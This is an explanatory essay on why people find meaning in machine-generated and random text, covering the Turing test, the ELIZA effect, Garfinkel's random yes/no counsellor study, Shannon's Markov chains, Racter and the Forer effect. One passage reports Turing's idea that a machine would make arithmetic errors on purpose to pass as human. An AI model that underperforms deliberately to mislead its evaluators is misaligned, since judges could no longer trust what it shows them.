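# How people read meaning into machine-generated text, and what their judgement can tell us about machine intelligence

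## Using a person to judge whether a machine is intelligent

People often find sense, intention or feeling in machine-generated text, even when it comes from a random process or a few simple rules. This matters because researchers have relied on human judgement since the mid-twentieth century to find out whether a machine is intelligent. In the best-known procedure, the Turing test, a judge holds a typed conversation and then tries to decide whether a human or a machine wrote the replies. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to continue text, have passed versions of this test. What that result shows about their intelligence depends partly on how readily the same judges would have mistaken a much simpler program for a human.

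### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game. An interrogator has to work out which of two unseen players is a man and which is a woman. They exchange typewritten messages, which hide the players' voices. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, and can lie about details such as the length of his hair. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does little good because the man can say the same. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

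Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. On the standard interpretation, which the philosopher James Moor defends, the game is simply between a machine and a human being. The judge may raise any subject. Turing's sample questions include a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge.

This is a three-party test: the judge talks to two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and picks the human. Turing also described a two-party test, in which the judge faces a single witness who may be either. His earliest version, in the 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, was a two-party test using chess. A person with pencil and paper follows written rules for choosing moves, doing by hand what a computer would do. Turing called this combination a "paper machine". A rather poor chess player plays against either this machine or another poor player, without knowing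 which. Turing thought the player might find it quite difficult to tell, and said he had done roughly this experiment. *Turing’s 1948 ‘Paper Chess Machine’ Test* (Łupkowski, 2019) treats the chess test as the prototype of the later test.

Turing returned to a test with a single witness in a BBC radio discussion of January 1952, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004). In this version, a jury replaced the lone interrogator. Each juror would judge many times, and the witness would sometimes be a man, to keep jurors from answering "machine" every time without thinking. The machine could pause before replying or make spelling mistakes. It would pass if it fooled "a considerable proportion" of the jury, none of whom should be an expert on machines. Turing did not say how large a proportion, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) calls his lack of detail about this version regrettable.

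Commentators disagree about whether the judge should question one witness or two. Copeland prefers the three-party form, with two witnesses, because a wary judge with one witness can call every doubtful case a machine. At the January 2000 round of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs that then used single witnesses, judges mistook a human for a computer ten times but never mistook a computer for a human. A judge who must choose between two witnesses can't call both machines. Łupkowski sees an advantage in the single witness, which avoids methodological objections that critics have raised against questioning two at once. The Loebner results support Copeland's concern, but a forced choice records only which witness seemed more human, even if the judge found both mechanical or both convincing.

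### The five-minute forecast

Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. In a three-party test, this means the judge would pick the machine as the human in at least 30% of rounds, a share called the machine's win rate. A machine that only just met this forecast would lose most of its rounds and do worse than the 50% expected if judges guessed. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, takes "average interrogator" to mean an average over the verdicts of many judges rather than any particular person.

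Turing was making a prediction about engineering, but later writers have often treated it as a pass mark. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) correctly notes that he specified no strict threshold. In *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025), however, visitors to a public science forum tried to tell human from machine writing about art, and the paper reports that their accuracy of 51.4%, close to guessing, comfortably meets "Turing's original benchmark of 30%". Copeland has also found the prediction reported backwards, as a claim that computers would deceive the interrogator 70% of the time.

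Whether a machine passes depends on the threshold. Under a 30% rule, it passes even if judges correctly identify it in 70% of rounds. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, call the 30% figure arbitrary and prefer 50%, because judges at that level do no better than chance. In his own paper, Turing comes closest to a scoring rule when he asks whether the interrogator is wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part as when the game is played between a man and a woman. This gives no fixed percentage, because the result depends on how well men pretend to be women. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists this comparison, the 70% figure and better-than-chance success as rival ways to score the game, with no agreement among scholars.

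Turing also had a harder contest in mind. In the 1952 broadcast, the mathematician Max Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred", and Turing agreed that it would take "at least 100 years". According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), he kept varying the conditions because he was using the game as a thought experiment rather than a fixed protocol. However, he also wrote that only doing the experiment could give his predictions really satisfactory support.

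### Seeming human, seeming intelligent, understanding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes whether machines have reached the 70 per cent level, which an experiment can settle, from whether anyone should then conclude that they think, which is a conceptual question. The two are easy to confuse because people can read several different judgements into a single verdict. A judge who picks the machine has decided that it seemed human, but a reader of the result may take this to mean that the machine seemed intelligent, or that it understood what the judge was talking about.

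Seeming human can conflict with seeming intelligent. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, waits about thirty seconds, and answers 105,621, when the correct sum is 105,721. Turing explains elsewhere that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away. Kabbach concludes that the test targets normal human behaviour, errors included, and that a program designed to be correct and exceptionally capable is badly suited to it. Turing also conceded that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" and still fail because it was too unlike what a man does.

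Whether a machine understands what it writes is a separate question. Turing compared a two-party version of his game to a *viva voce*, an oral examination that shows a teacher whether a pupil really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks the writer of a sonnet why the first line has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the writer answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the writer replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Reciting a memorised sonnet would seem intelligent until the examiner asked questions like these.

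Philosophers dispute what "understand" means. A workable sense is that a person or program understands a text to the extent that it connects the words with what they are about and can use that connection, for example to draw an unstated conclusion or notice that a sentence is absurd. Some would also require conscious experience, or direct contact with the things the words refer to. Others hold that anything that can reliably make and use these connections fully understands. On all these views, understanding is a property of the person or program that produces the words, whereas seeming human or intelligent depends on a judge's impression. A judge who attributes understanding to a program may therefore be mistaken.

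### What the judge brings

In a passage of the 1948 report that Copeland quotes, Turing wrote that whether a thing seems intelligent to us depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on what the thing is like. One person might find a machine intelligent and another might not, because the second had found out the rules of its behaviour. In the 1952 broadcast, he said that once people can see cause and effect working themselves out, they stop calling the process thinking and regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work".

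That is a bias against machines, but Turing had also met a bias in their favour. He reported that playing chess against a paper machine, whose moves came from a list of written rules, gave a definite feeling of "pitting one's wits against something alive".

His reaction is an instance of pattern-seeking, the tendency to find order, intention or meaning in material whether or not anyone put it there. Psychologists use the word *apophenia* for seeing connections between unrelated things, as when a gambler finds a system in past roulette numbers. *Pareidolia* is seeing a definite image, very often a face, in a vague or accidental shape such as a cloud or an electrical socket. Readers can do something similar with text. For most of history, they were nearly always right to assume that a sentence had an author who meant something by it.

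The tendency to read meaning into text is called the ELIZA effect when the text comes from a computer, after a 1960s program that kept up a conversation largely by turning the user's own phrases into questions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it as people's susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols", especially words, that computers have strung together. Harkness (2017), in *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review*, quotes this definition and Hofstadter's deliberately trivial example of someone who believes that a cash machine is grateful for a deposit slip because its screen displays "THANK YOU".

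Few people would make that mistake. Hofstadter was more worried about subtler cases. One of his examples is a program that people describe as making an analogy between heat flowing through a metal bar and water flowing through a pipe. The program received a short list of assertions such as "Liquid (water)", which it matched against another short list. It had no store of knowledge about water or heat to connect these terms to. In the excerpts Harkness gives, Hofstadter calls the terms "empty tokens that have the form of English words" and complains that even sophisticated writers on artificial intelligence often make this kind of error. A reader who sees "water" thinks of wetness and of things that spill, and needs some effort to remember that the program contained none of this.

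### A verdict as evidence

Moor justifies the Turing test as an inductive test and rejects the common view of it as an operational definition. Passing, in other words, is evidence that a machine thinks, and does not make it true by definition. The same approach works for understanding, and it allows a precise statement of the problem that pattern-seeking creates. Let *U* stand for "the source understands" and *V* for "the judge says that it does". Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

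$$\frac{P(U \mid V)}{P(\text{not } U \mid V)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(V \mid U)}{P(V \mid \text{not } U)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the rate at which judges give the verdict to sources that understand, divided by the rate at which they give it to sources that do not. The verdict is evidence of understanding only if this ratio exceeds 1, and the higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence.

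Suppose that judges credit 90% of the sources that understand with understanding, and also 60% of those that do not. A source that understands is then 1.5 times as likely to be credited as one that does not. If someone initially gave a machine a 10% chance of understanding, or odds of 1 to 9, a verdict that it understands raises the odds to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%. The same result follows from counting cases. Of 1,000 sources, 100 understand, and judges credit 90 of them. Judges also credit 540 of the 900 that do not understand, so only 90 of the 630 credited sources, or one in seven, understand.

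The judges in this example are good at recognising understanding where it exists, but their positive verdicts are less reliable because they also credit many sources that do not understand. If they credited only 5% of those sources, the ratio would be 18, and a positive verdict would raise the probability of understanding from 10% to 67%. If they credited 90% of both kinds, the verdict would carry no information. Generous judges are more informative when they say no. With the original figures, a refusal is four times as likely for a source that does not understand, and it lowers the probability of understanding from 10% to under 3%.

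Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Ten independent verdicts with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply to a ratio of nearly 58, which is strong evidence. But judges who share a habit of reading meaning into fluent sentences will tend to go wrong over the same texts, and in that case the tenth verdict adds little to the first. (Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well judges tell two kinds of source apart from how ready they are to say yes.)

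Experimenters can't work out the ratio from the machine under test, because they don't know whether it understands. They can, however, measure how judges respond to a control, a source known to lack the property in question. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA as a control when they tested whether GPT-4 could pass for human. They would count GPT-4 as having passed only if judges did better than chance at identifying ELIZA but not at identifying GPT-4. Success with ELIZA would show that the set-up could expose a poor imitation. An even simpler control for understanding is a source whose replies don't depend on what the judge has written, such as a coin toss.

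## Making sense of answers chosen at random

The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel had people talk to a source whose replies did not depend on what they asked. He ran his first such experiment in 1946, while teaching for a few months at Georgia Tech in Atlanta. People in a conversation received a random "yes" or "no" to whatever they said, and treated these as real answers. From 1955 he used a related exercise with his students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Towards the end of the decade, he and a graduate student, Peter McHugh, turned it into a laboratory study.

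Most readers know the study from chapter 3 of Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). Ethnomethodology is his name for the study of the methods ordinary people use to make sense of everyday life. *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures (1959)* (Garfinkel, 2019), written for a sociology congress in Italy, gives a longer account and also records how the students reacted when they learned the truth.

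### The counsellor in the next room

Ten undergraduates were told that the Department of Psychiatry was exploring alternatives to psychotherapy as a way of advising people about personal problems. Each student spoke over an intercom to a man in the next room, supposedly a student counsellor in training. The student described a serious problem and then asked yes-or-no questions about it. After a standard pause, the man replied "My answer is yes" or "My answer is no". The student then unplugged the intercom so that the man couldn't hear, recorded some comments on the answer, and plugged it back in for the next question.

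Garfinkel had used a table of random numbers to fix the answers beforehand, half of them yes and half no. Students who asked the same number of questions received the same series of answers. The instructions mentioned that most people wanted to ask at least ten questions, and none of the students had difficulty doing so. Afterwards they summed up their impressions and were interviewed.

Garfinkel prints two of the transcripts in full. One student is Jewish and has been dating a non-Jewish girl for two months, which his father dislikes but hasn't forbidden. The other has poor grades in physics and wonders whether to change to mathematics. Both students received the same first nine answers.

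| Answer | The first student asked whether | The physics student asked whether |
|---|---|---|
| No | he should go on dating the girl | he should change his major |
| Yes | he should talk to his father again | he could get a physics degree, given a required course he dreaded |
| Yes | he should still date her if his father agreed without meaning it | he could improve his study habits |
| Yes | his mother should find out what his father really thought | he had enough incentive to get the degree |
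| No | he should tell the girl about the trouble at home | he could study at home |
| No | he should ask her to convert if they married | he should study at school every evening |
| Yes | they should bring up their children in a neutral religion | he should study in the campus library |
| No | they should move away from their parents | he could learn to work without staying up late |
| No | they should tell the children about the religious difference, or hide it | he could still get a physics degree |

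Ten yes-or-no answers can form only 1,024 different series, and the details about a father or a physics course came entirely from the students' questions. Garfinkel found that students very commonly credited the adviser with thoughts they had put into words themselves. When the physics student asked whether he should study at school every evening and heard "My answer is no", he commented, "He says I shouldn't come to school and study."

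### How a "no" became advice

The first student took the opening "no" as the counsellor's opinion about his girlfriend and began looking for the reason behind it, though the counsellor had given none. He said his father's dislike might grow, or an outsider might see things "that I am blind to at this moment".

The second answer, that he should talk to his father again, seemed reasonable to him, and he began to think about what to say. He then asked whether he should keep seeing the girl if his father gave permission but plainly didn't mean it. The "yes" surprised him and fitted badly with the first answer, which had been against dating her. He supposed that the counsellor was "not quite aware of my dad" and said that they would look into it further. This puzzle led him to ask next whether his mother should talk to his father. None of the ten students worked from a prepared list of questions.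 Each answer suggested what to ask next, and a student who got an unsatisfying answer would wait for later ones to make its meaning clear.

In the ninth exchange, the student changed the question to fit the answer. He asked whether he and the girl, if they married, should tell their children about the religious difference, or bring them up in the new religion and let them think their parents had always believed in it. The answer was "no", which doesn't settle an either-or question. He took it to mean that they shouldn't hide the difference, and agreed that the children "should be told" because they would find out anyway. If he had applied it to the first half of his question, it would have meant the opposite, and he might well have found reasons for that too.

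In his summary, he complained that the counsellor could hardly answer fully without knowing the people involved. Yet he said the answers made a lot of sense and were what he would have expected from "someone who fully understood the situation". He added, "I heard what I wanted to hear in most of the situations."

Garfinkel called this the documentary method of interpretation, a phrase he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A person treats a remark as evidence of some underlying pattern, in this case the counsellor's advice, and then uses the pattern to work out what the next remark means. Because people interpret each answer through the pattern, an answer that doesn't fit at first seldom overturns it. The students also judged advice reasonable if it agreed with what they assumed any competent adviser would know about families, religion and college.

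### Contradictions and suspicion

The physics student ran into a more serious contradiction. The second answer was that he could get a physics degree, and the ninth was that he couldn't. He wondered aloud what he should do and then asked, "Are you still there?"

In *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* (1990), the anthropologist David Zeitlyn explains the crisis by going back to the first answer, that the student should not change his subject. Zeitlyn assumes that a student who isn't going to get a degree in physics ought to change. The advice to stay then implies that he will get the degree, but the ninth answer contradicts this. Formal logic can show that one of these statements must be given up, but not which one. In Zeitlyn's reading, the student took the contradiction as a rejection of his question. People reject questions this way in ordinary talk, for example by answering "Shall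 we go to the pub?" with "Have you looked in your diary?" The student then asked whether he should leave college altogether, and the next answer on the list was "yes".

He concluded that pursuing a degree would be foolish, and that he didn't need one to become an inventor. He also came close to guessing what had happened. He said the conversation was based on something people should learn as children, which is to ask themselves questions, answer yes or no, and think out why either answer might be right.

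Other students explained contradictions by deciding that the adviser had since learned more, had changed his mind or didn't know the problem well enough. Sometimes they blamed the way they had worded their questions. *The Logic of Divinatory Reasoning* (De Vos, 2017) analyses sessions from the same experiment using a formal logic in which a chain of reasoning can have a question as its conclusion. In De Vos's analysis, people limited to yes-or-no questions can take "no" to mean "no, unless". A later "yes" need not contradict that answer, because the exception may apply.

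Both writers compare the students with diviners among the Mambila people of Cameroon. A Mambila diviner places a pot containing a stick, a stone and some marked leaves over a spider's burrow, and taps the pot while asking a question with two possible answers. The spider comes out and disturbs the leaves, and the diviner reads the answer from where they lie. According to de Vos, when several spiders give conflicting answers to the same question, diviners often take this as a sign that they should rephrase the question or think about the problem differently. The diviners know that the answers come from a spider moving leaves, and no experimenter has deceived them. The comparison suggests that people can reason like Garfinkel's students without believing that a human adviser is replying, although the diviners trust the procedure to reveal the truth.

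McHugh published more examples in 1968, but Zeitlyn describes them as coming from the same experiment, so they are not independent confirmation. McHugh was one of Garfinkel's experimenters, and the first student refers to his counsellor as "Mr. McHugh".

Some of Garfinkel's students suspected a trick, though more considered the possibility than tested it. Students who became suspicious heard the reply as a sound that just happened to follow the question, and for a while they didn't want to continue. Suspicion was hard to keep up, and many students saw the sense of the answer "anyway". Their suspicion was least likely to last when the answers agreed with what they already thought and wanted to do.

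Even students who suspected a trick usually found a pattern, because they began to hear the replies as evidence of how the trick worked. They found it very difficult to grasp that the answers were random and had nothing to do with them. When they learned about the deception, they were "intensely chagrined". Most still believed that the study was about ways of giving advice, so they criticised the procedure as a poor one.

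### Relevance and bridging

The students were relying on habits that normally serve people well. In his lecture "Logic and Conversation", the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation presume that the other speaker is cooperating, and in particular that their remarks are relevant. In one of his examples, a man standing by his car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply doesn't mention petrol, but the driver concludes that the garage is probably open and selling it, since otherwise the remark would be irrelevant.

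To reason this way, a listener presumes that the speaker means to help, then works out what else the speaker must believe. Garfinkel's students presumed this of a counsellor who had promised to answer as well as he could. If such a man says "no" to an either-or question, he must have one of the alternatives in mind, and it makes sense to work out which. The inference failed here because nobody had chosen the answer in response to the question.

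Readers make similar inferences when they connect one sentence with the next. In 1974 the psychologists Susan Haviland and Herbert Clark measured how long people took to understand sentences such as "The beer was warm." People took longer when the sentence before it said only that someone had checked the picnic supplies than when it said that someone had taken beer out of the car, because they had to infer that the supplies included beer. Psychologists call this a bridging inference. People were also slower after a sentence saying that a man was especially fond of beer, which mentions beer but doesn't introduce any particular beer to be warm, so the absence of the word "beer" alone doesn't explain the delay.

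A writer who mentions picnic supplies and then warm beer expects the reader to connect the two. A random "no" has no intended connection to what came before. The student who decided that his father's dislike would probably grow supplied the connection himself, but he couldn't have known this from the experience of making the inference.

### Hearing phrases in vowel sounds

Some years before Garfinkel's first experiment, the psychologist B. F. Skinner had shown that listeners would supply even the words themselves. In 1936, at Harvard, he recorded himself making meaningless, word-like sounds. According to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Summator Files*, people listened to these sounds repeatedly until they thought they understood what the voice was saying, and an experimenter wrote down their reports. Skinner called the device the verbal summator. In the foundation's extended edition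 of *Verbal Behavior*, he describes the effect as "like fragments of natural speech heard through a wall".

The listeners did hear a man's voice, but he wasn't saying anything. Skinner traced some of what they heard to identifiable causes. He attributed most of it to each listener's own history, and so thought the device could reveal something about the person. *B.F. Skinner and the auditory inkblot* (2003) recounts that he once described it as a device for "snaring out complexes", much like a version of the Rorschach inkblots for the ear. He soon lost interest in this use, but clinicians developed several tests from the device, including the tautophone, before the technique fell out of use.

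What people hear in such material also depends on the sounds themselves. The psychologist Richard Warren played listeners repeated sequences of three to ten steady vowels, each lasting 30 to 100 milliseconds. They heard words, and the words changed when he reordered the vowels. Similarly, Garfinkel's students supplied the reasons, but the random answers determined whether they had to find reasons for staying in college or for leaving it.

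### Delusion or ordinary conversation

Garfinkel designed the procedure to exaggerate something he believed people do in all conversation, and he didn't think his students were deluded. He argued that sociologists do it too when they interview people and decide only afterwards what an earlier answer meant. He later took the same approach to conversations with the early programs ELIZA and LYRIC. The psychologist Chris French, writing in The Skeptic, presents the study as an example of "our bias towards seeing meaning when it isn't really there". He compares the students to therapy clients who hear profound insight in whatever the therapist says.

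The students' methods were ordinary and mostly sensible. If a real counsellor had been choosing the answers, they would have been right to assume he had his reasons, and to ask another question when two answers clashed. But the experiment removed a safeguard of ordinary conversation. Someone who misunderstands a friend will often find out from the friend's next remark, because the friend is responding to what they just said. Garfinkel's answers were chosen at random, so they couldn't correct a misunderstanding in this way. French is therefore right that the students credited the counsellor with an understanding that wasn't there. Garfinkel's account better explains why they did so, and why people who aren't especially inclined to trust oracles might do the same.

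Some answers would also have made sense by chance. If a student would have accepted only one of the two possible answers to each question as sensible, a coin toss would still give that answer half the time, and ten tosses would give at least four sensible answers in 83% of sessions. Students needed ingenuity only to make sense of the other answers, and they needed less of it when either answer to a question would have seemed plausible.

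The study is weak evidence of how readily people in general do this. Garfinkel called it a demonstration. It used ten students from one university, and he chose the two transcripts as illustrations. He reports what students "typically" did, or what "many" did, without giving numbers. French writes that most participants were satisfied that the counsellor fully understood them and was giving good advice, but the 1959 account contains no such count. The physics student also said that one of the last answers he received left him "somewhat unhappy".

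The procedure also encouraged the behaviour that Garfinkel was looking for. Students had to find something to say aloud about every answer, and they had heard that most people asked at least ten questions. Not every reply was random. When the physics student asked whether the counsellor was still there, just as his confidence was failing, the experimenter answered the question, saying "Yes I am". The experimenter confirmed this again later in the session. Zeitlyn asks readers to imagine how the student would have reacted to "My answer is no". A smaller irregularity is that the other transcript contains four yeses and six noes, although Garfinkel says that the answers were evenly divided.

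The most important limitation of the 1959 account is that it describes no comparison with real advice. Some later writers credit Garfinkel with finding that people were often more satisfied with random answers, but this study can't support that claim, because everyone in it received random answers. The transcripts show that a person can find understanding in random answers, but not how often this happens, or whether the students would have noticed a difference if someone had really been listening. To find out, an experimenter could give half the students random answers and the other half answers from a real counsellor, also limited to "yes" and "no", and then ask all of them how well the counsellor had understood their problem.

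## Why random and empty sentences can seem meaningful

Garfinkel's random answers were single words, and the students' questions supplied nearly all the other content. A random process can also write whole sentences, and readers find sense in these for two reasons. First, if each word follows naturally from the last few, a passage feels like English even when it makes no overall point. Second, a vague sentence made of general, weighty words contains little that could be wrong and leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

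### Choosing each word by the one before

The American mathematician Claude Shannon showed that text with no meaning behind it can start to resemble English if its letters follow some of the patterns of English. His paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which founded information theory, includes a series of "approximations to English". For the first, he picked from the 26 letters and the space with equal probability, which gave strings like "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Picking letters as often as they occur in English gave "OCRO HLI RGWR". When he also made each letter depend on the one before it, he got "ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE", which contains real words and can almost be read aloud.

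He then moved from letters to words. Picking words by frequency alone produced "REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT". Making each word depend on the previous one produced a passage that included "FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER THAT THE CHARACTER OF THIS POINT". Shannon noticed that his samples tended to be coherent over about twice the span of text that his method took into account. Using only a book, he would pick a word, turn to another page, read until he found the same word, write down the word after it, and repeat the process with that new word.

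Mathematicians call this kind of process a Markov chain. The probability of each step depends only on the current state, which in this case is the last word. To estimate the probabilities from a sample of text, one counts:

$$P(\text{next word is } b \mid \text{last word is } a) = \frac{\text{number of times } b \text{ follows } a}{\text{number of times any word follows } a}$$

Suppose the whole sample is "my father lost the farm and my brother lost the war". The chain then needs only this table:

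| Last word | What follows it in the sample |
|---|---|
| my | father, brother |
| father | lost |
| brother | lost |
| lost | the, the |
| the | farm, war |
| farm | and |
| and | my |
| war | nothing, so the text stops |

After "my", a coin toss chooses between "father" and "brother". The next two words have to be "lost the", and a second toss chooses between "farm" and "war". That makes four equally likely openings, two of which never occur in the sample, including "my father lost the war". A reader might wonder which war it was and whether the father was a general, but the table only records which words came next.

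A chain can also choose each word based on several preceding words. If it uses the last two, "my father lost the war" is still possible, because both "farm" and "war" follow "lost the" in the sample. If it uses the last three, only "farm" follows "father lost the", so the chain copies the sample. Using more preceding words makes the text smoother, but the chain then needs a much larger sample to produce anything new.

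### Remembering nonsense

Two Harvard psychologists, Miller and Selfridge (1950), soon used Shannon's idea to study memory in *Verbal Context and the Recall of Meaningful Material*. They needed lists of words that resembled English to different degrees. Counting how often long sequences of words occur would have taken far too long, so they had people supply the words instead. They gave someone a common word such as "he" to use in a sentence, noted the word that came straight after it, and gave only that word to the next person. For lists closer to English, each person saw several of the preceding words. Everyone had a sensible sentence in mind, but the lists came out as nonsense because each person saw only the last word or few words.

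Miller and Selfridge numbered their lists by "order of approximation". At order 5, for instance, each contributor saw the last four words. The lists covered orders 0 to 5 and order 7, along with passages from published fiction and biography. Order 0 lists were drawn at random from the 30,000 most common English words. A full set had 32 lists, with one each of 10, 20, 30 and 50 words for each of the eight kinds of text. Twenty people, mostly students, each listened to one of two such sets and wrote down as many words as they could remember after each list.

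People remembered a larger share of the words as the lists came closer to English. In 10-word lists, links spanning more than two words helped little. People remembered 20-word lists as well at order 3 as they did real prose, but with 50-word lists they did about as well only at orders 5 and 7. One order-5 list includes the words "a wonderful place wasn't it even pleasant", and people remembered lists like this as easily as a passage from a novel. Miller and Selfridge concluded that prose is easy to learn because the short-range links between its words are familiar, not because of its meaning as such.

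Remembering a passage is different from thinking it makes sense, and the experimenters didn't ask people whether the passages made sense. They also gave credit for words recalled in any order, so a person could score well without remembering what a real passage meant. Within each length, people heard the most random list first and the real prose last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Practice less easily explains why recall levelled off at a different order for each length. The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that local order makes nonsense easier to take in.

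### Mark V. Shaney and Racter

In the 1980s, readers met Markov text outside the laboratory. Rob Pike, Bruce Ellis and Don Mitchell, three researchers at Bell Labs, wrote a program that posted under the name Mark V. Shaney on Usenet, a network of text discussion groups older than the Web. The program saved every run of three words in its training text, started from two of the words, and repeatedly added a word that had followed the last two (Programming Praxis, *Mark V. Shaney*, 2009). The researchers applied it to net.singles, a group for single people. One of its posts contains the sentence "Subjectively, I have also acted in this weekend."

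According to the entry *Mark V. Shaney* on Kris Yotam's wiki, many readers thought that a real person was writing these posts, which were sometimes uncannily topical. They were topical because they randomly recombined the words of people who were discussing dating. Nobody seems to have counted how many readers the posts fooled, or how many saw the joke and kept quiet.

*Mark V. Shaney rides again*, a later post on Joho the Blog, describes a comment on the blog presented as a report from Baghdad by "1st Lt. Mark V. Shaney" of the US Marines. The blogger noticed that the sentences were only "almost-coherent" and that the lieutenant had given a conservative policy centre's site as his web address. He first suspected that the centre was sending Shaney to various blogs with the same cheerful message. He could tell that something was wrong, but he explained it by a human motive until he searched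 for the name.

Racter, a program by William Chamberlain and Thomas Etter, used grammar more directly. In 1984 Warner published a collection of its output, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, as "the first book ever written by a computer". *Constructing the Other Half of The Policeman's Beard* (Henrickson, 2021) traces how the book came about. A newspaper account from the time describes a program that strung words together at random within rules of English grammar. The program also had information about which of its 2,400 words went together, so it could write that Sarah ravenously eats the lettuce, but not that she coldly flies the parking meter. One passage describes a jackal watching a crow and includes the question, "Will the jackal eat the crow?"

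Chamberlain wrote in the introduction that the book was "completely unedited" apart from a spelling check. But he had chosen which pieces to print and in what order, and the artist Joan Hall had made collages to go with them. Her collage for a rambling passage about electrons, cats, dogs and a broken mirror put them all in one scene, which gave readers a connection that the text had barely made. The reviewer Jorn Barger raised a more serious doubt. He argued that the publicly sold version of Racter's programming language couldn't have produced the book, and that the program must have filled in templates that Chamberlain had deliberately made wacky. The code behind the book appears to be lost, so nobody can check how much of a given sentence Chamberlain had written beforehand. Chamberlain himself described the basic method as putting words into the blanks of an old joke, which fits Barger's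 account fairly well.

Selection alone can make a program look much better than it is. The columnist A. K. Dewdney once took part in a student project to make a computer imitate the poet e. e. cummings. The computer printed "about a bushel of poetry", and the only line he could recall was "The one bright star lit feebly this wick." If one random sentence in a hundred is striking by luck, a program that prints 10,000 sentences gives its editor about 100 good ones, enough for a short book, and readers never see the other 9,900.

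Dewdney also thought that readers forgive nonsense more easily than bad grammar. Henrickson suggests this is because readers tend to blame themselves when a grammatical sentence makes no sense.

### Skimming GPT-2

In 2019 the writer Sarah Constantin made a similar argument about a much more capable program. OpenAI had just released samples from GPT-2, an early language model, which it had selected from a larger number. Constantin found that the samples looked entirely normal if she skimmed them for style and key words. One read like a press release about the discovery of unicorns. She had to concentrate to notice that the scientists had named the animals after their single horn, but that the animals had four horns in the next sentence. In another sample, a scene in the style of *The Lord of the Rings*, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk.

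Some of Constantin's acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong with the samples even when she asked them to look for flaws. She herself noticed the absurdities in a passage on Spanish history, but a passage about video games seemed fine to her because the subject bored her. She thought that when people can't follow a paragraph, they usually assume that the writer knew what it meant. She recommended that they treat the paragraph as though they hadn't read it.

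This was the experience of one person and a few people she knew, so it doesn't show how many readers would have missed the mistakes. Inattention may be only part of the explanation. Readers often correct small errors without noticing, as when they skip over a repeated "the", and they may repair a contradiction in the same way. Language models have since improved, and careful reading is no longer a dependable way to identify their text. Models in 2026 can keep the details of a long document consistent and write proofs that a computer can verify.

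### One personality sketch for everyone

Local word order can't explain why a reader finds a sentence deep or feels that it describes them personally. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) had his psychology class fill in his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a questionnaire which covered topics such as hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later, each of the 39 students received the same typed personality sketch, with their own name on it. Its 13 statements, such as "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you," came mostly from a newsstand astrology book.

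The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5. The mean was 4.26, and 34 students gave it a 4 or a 5. They rated the questionnaire slightly higher as a tool for revealing personality, with a mean of 4.31 on the same scale. They also marked each of the thirteen statements as true, false or uncertain, and on average accepted about ten. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic.

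Forer's explanation was that people recognise a common trait in themselves without noticing that everyone else has it too. The students were probably right that they were self-critical, but they mistakenly took this as a sign that the questionnaire worked. A statement that is true of 97% of people will fit a student 97% of the time even if the sketch containing it was chosen at random, so a fit is almost no evidence that the questionnaire works.

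Once a student had accepted enough of the statements, the exact number made little difference to their opinion of the questionnaire. The most critical student accepted only five and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the questionnaire 4. A few vague successes were enough to convince students that the test was good, even when there were more failures.

Forer didn't give any of the students a sketch based on their own answers, so his experiment can't show whether they would have preferred one. They also had reason to trust a sketch from their own teacher. Three weeks after revealing the trick, Forer asked the students to recall their ratings. Of the 16 present who had given the sketch a 5, eight remembered giving it a lower rating, so what people say afterwards about how convinced they were may be unreliable.

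### Sentences made from buzzwords

Forer's statements were vague but intelligible. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) went further and tested sentences that nobody had meant anything by. Two websites generated these by putting impressive words into grammatical patterns at random, and one of them took its words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a popular writer on alternative medicine. A typical result is "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." The paper uses the word "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, for talk that is meant to impress and is made without concern for the truth.

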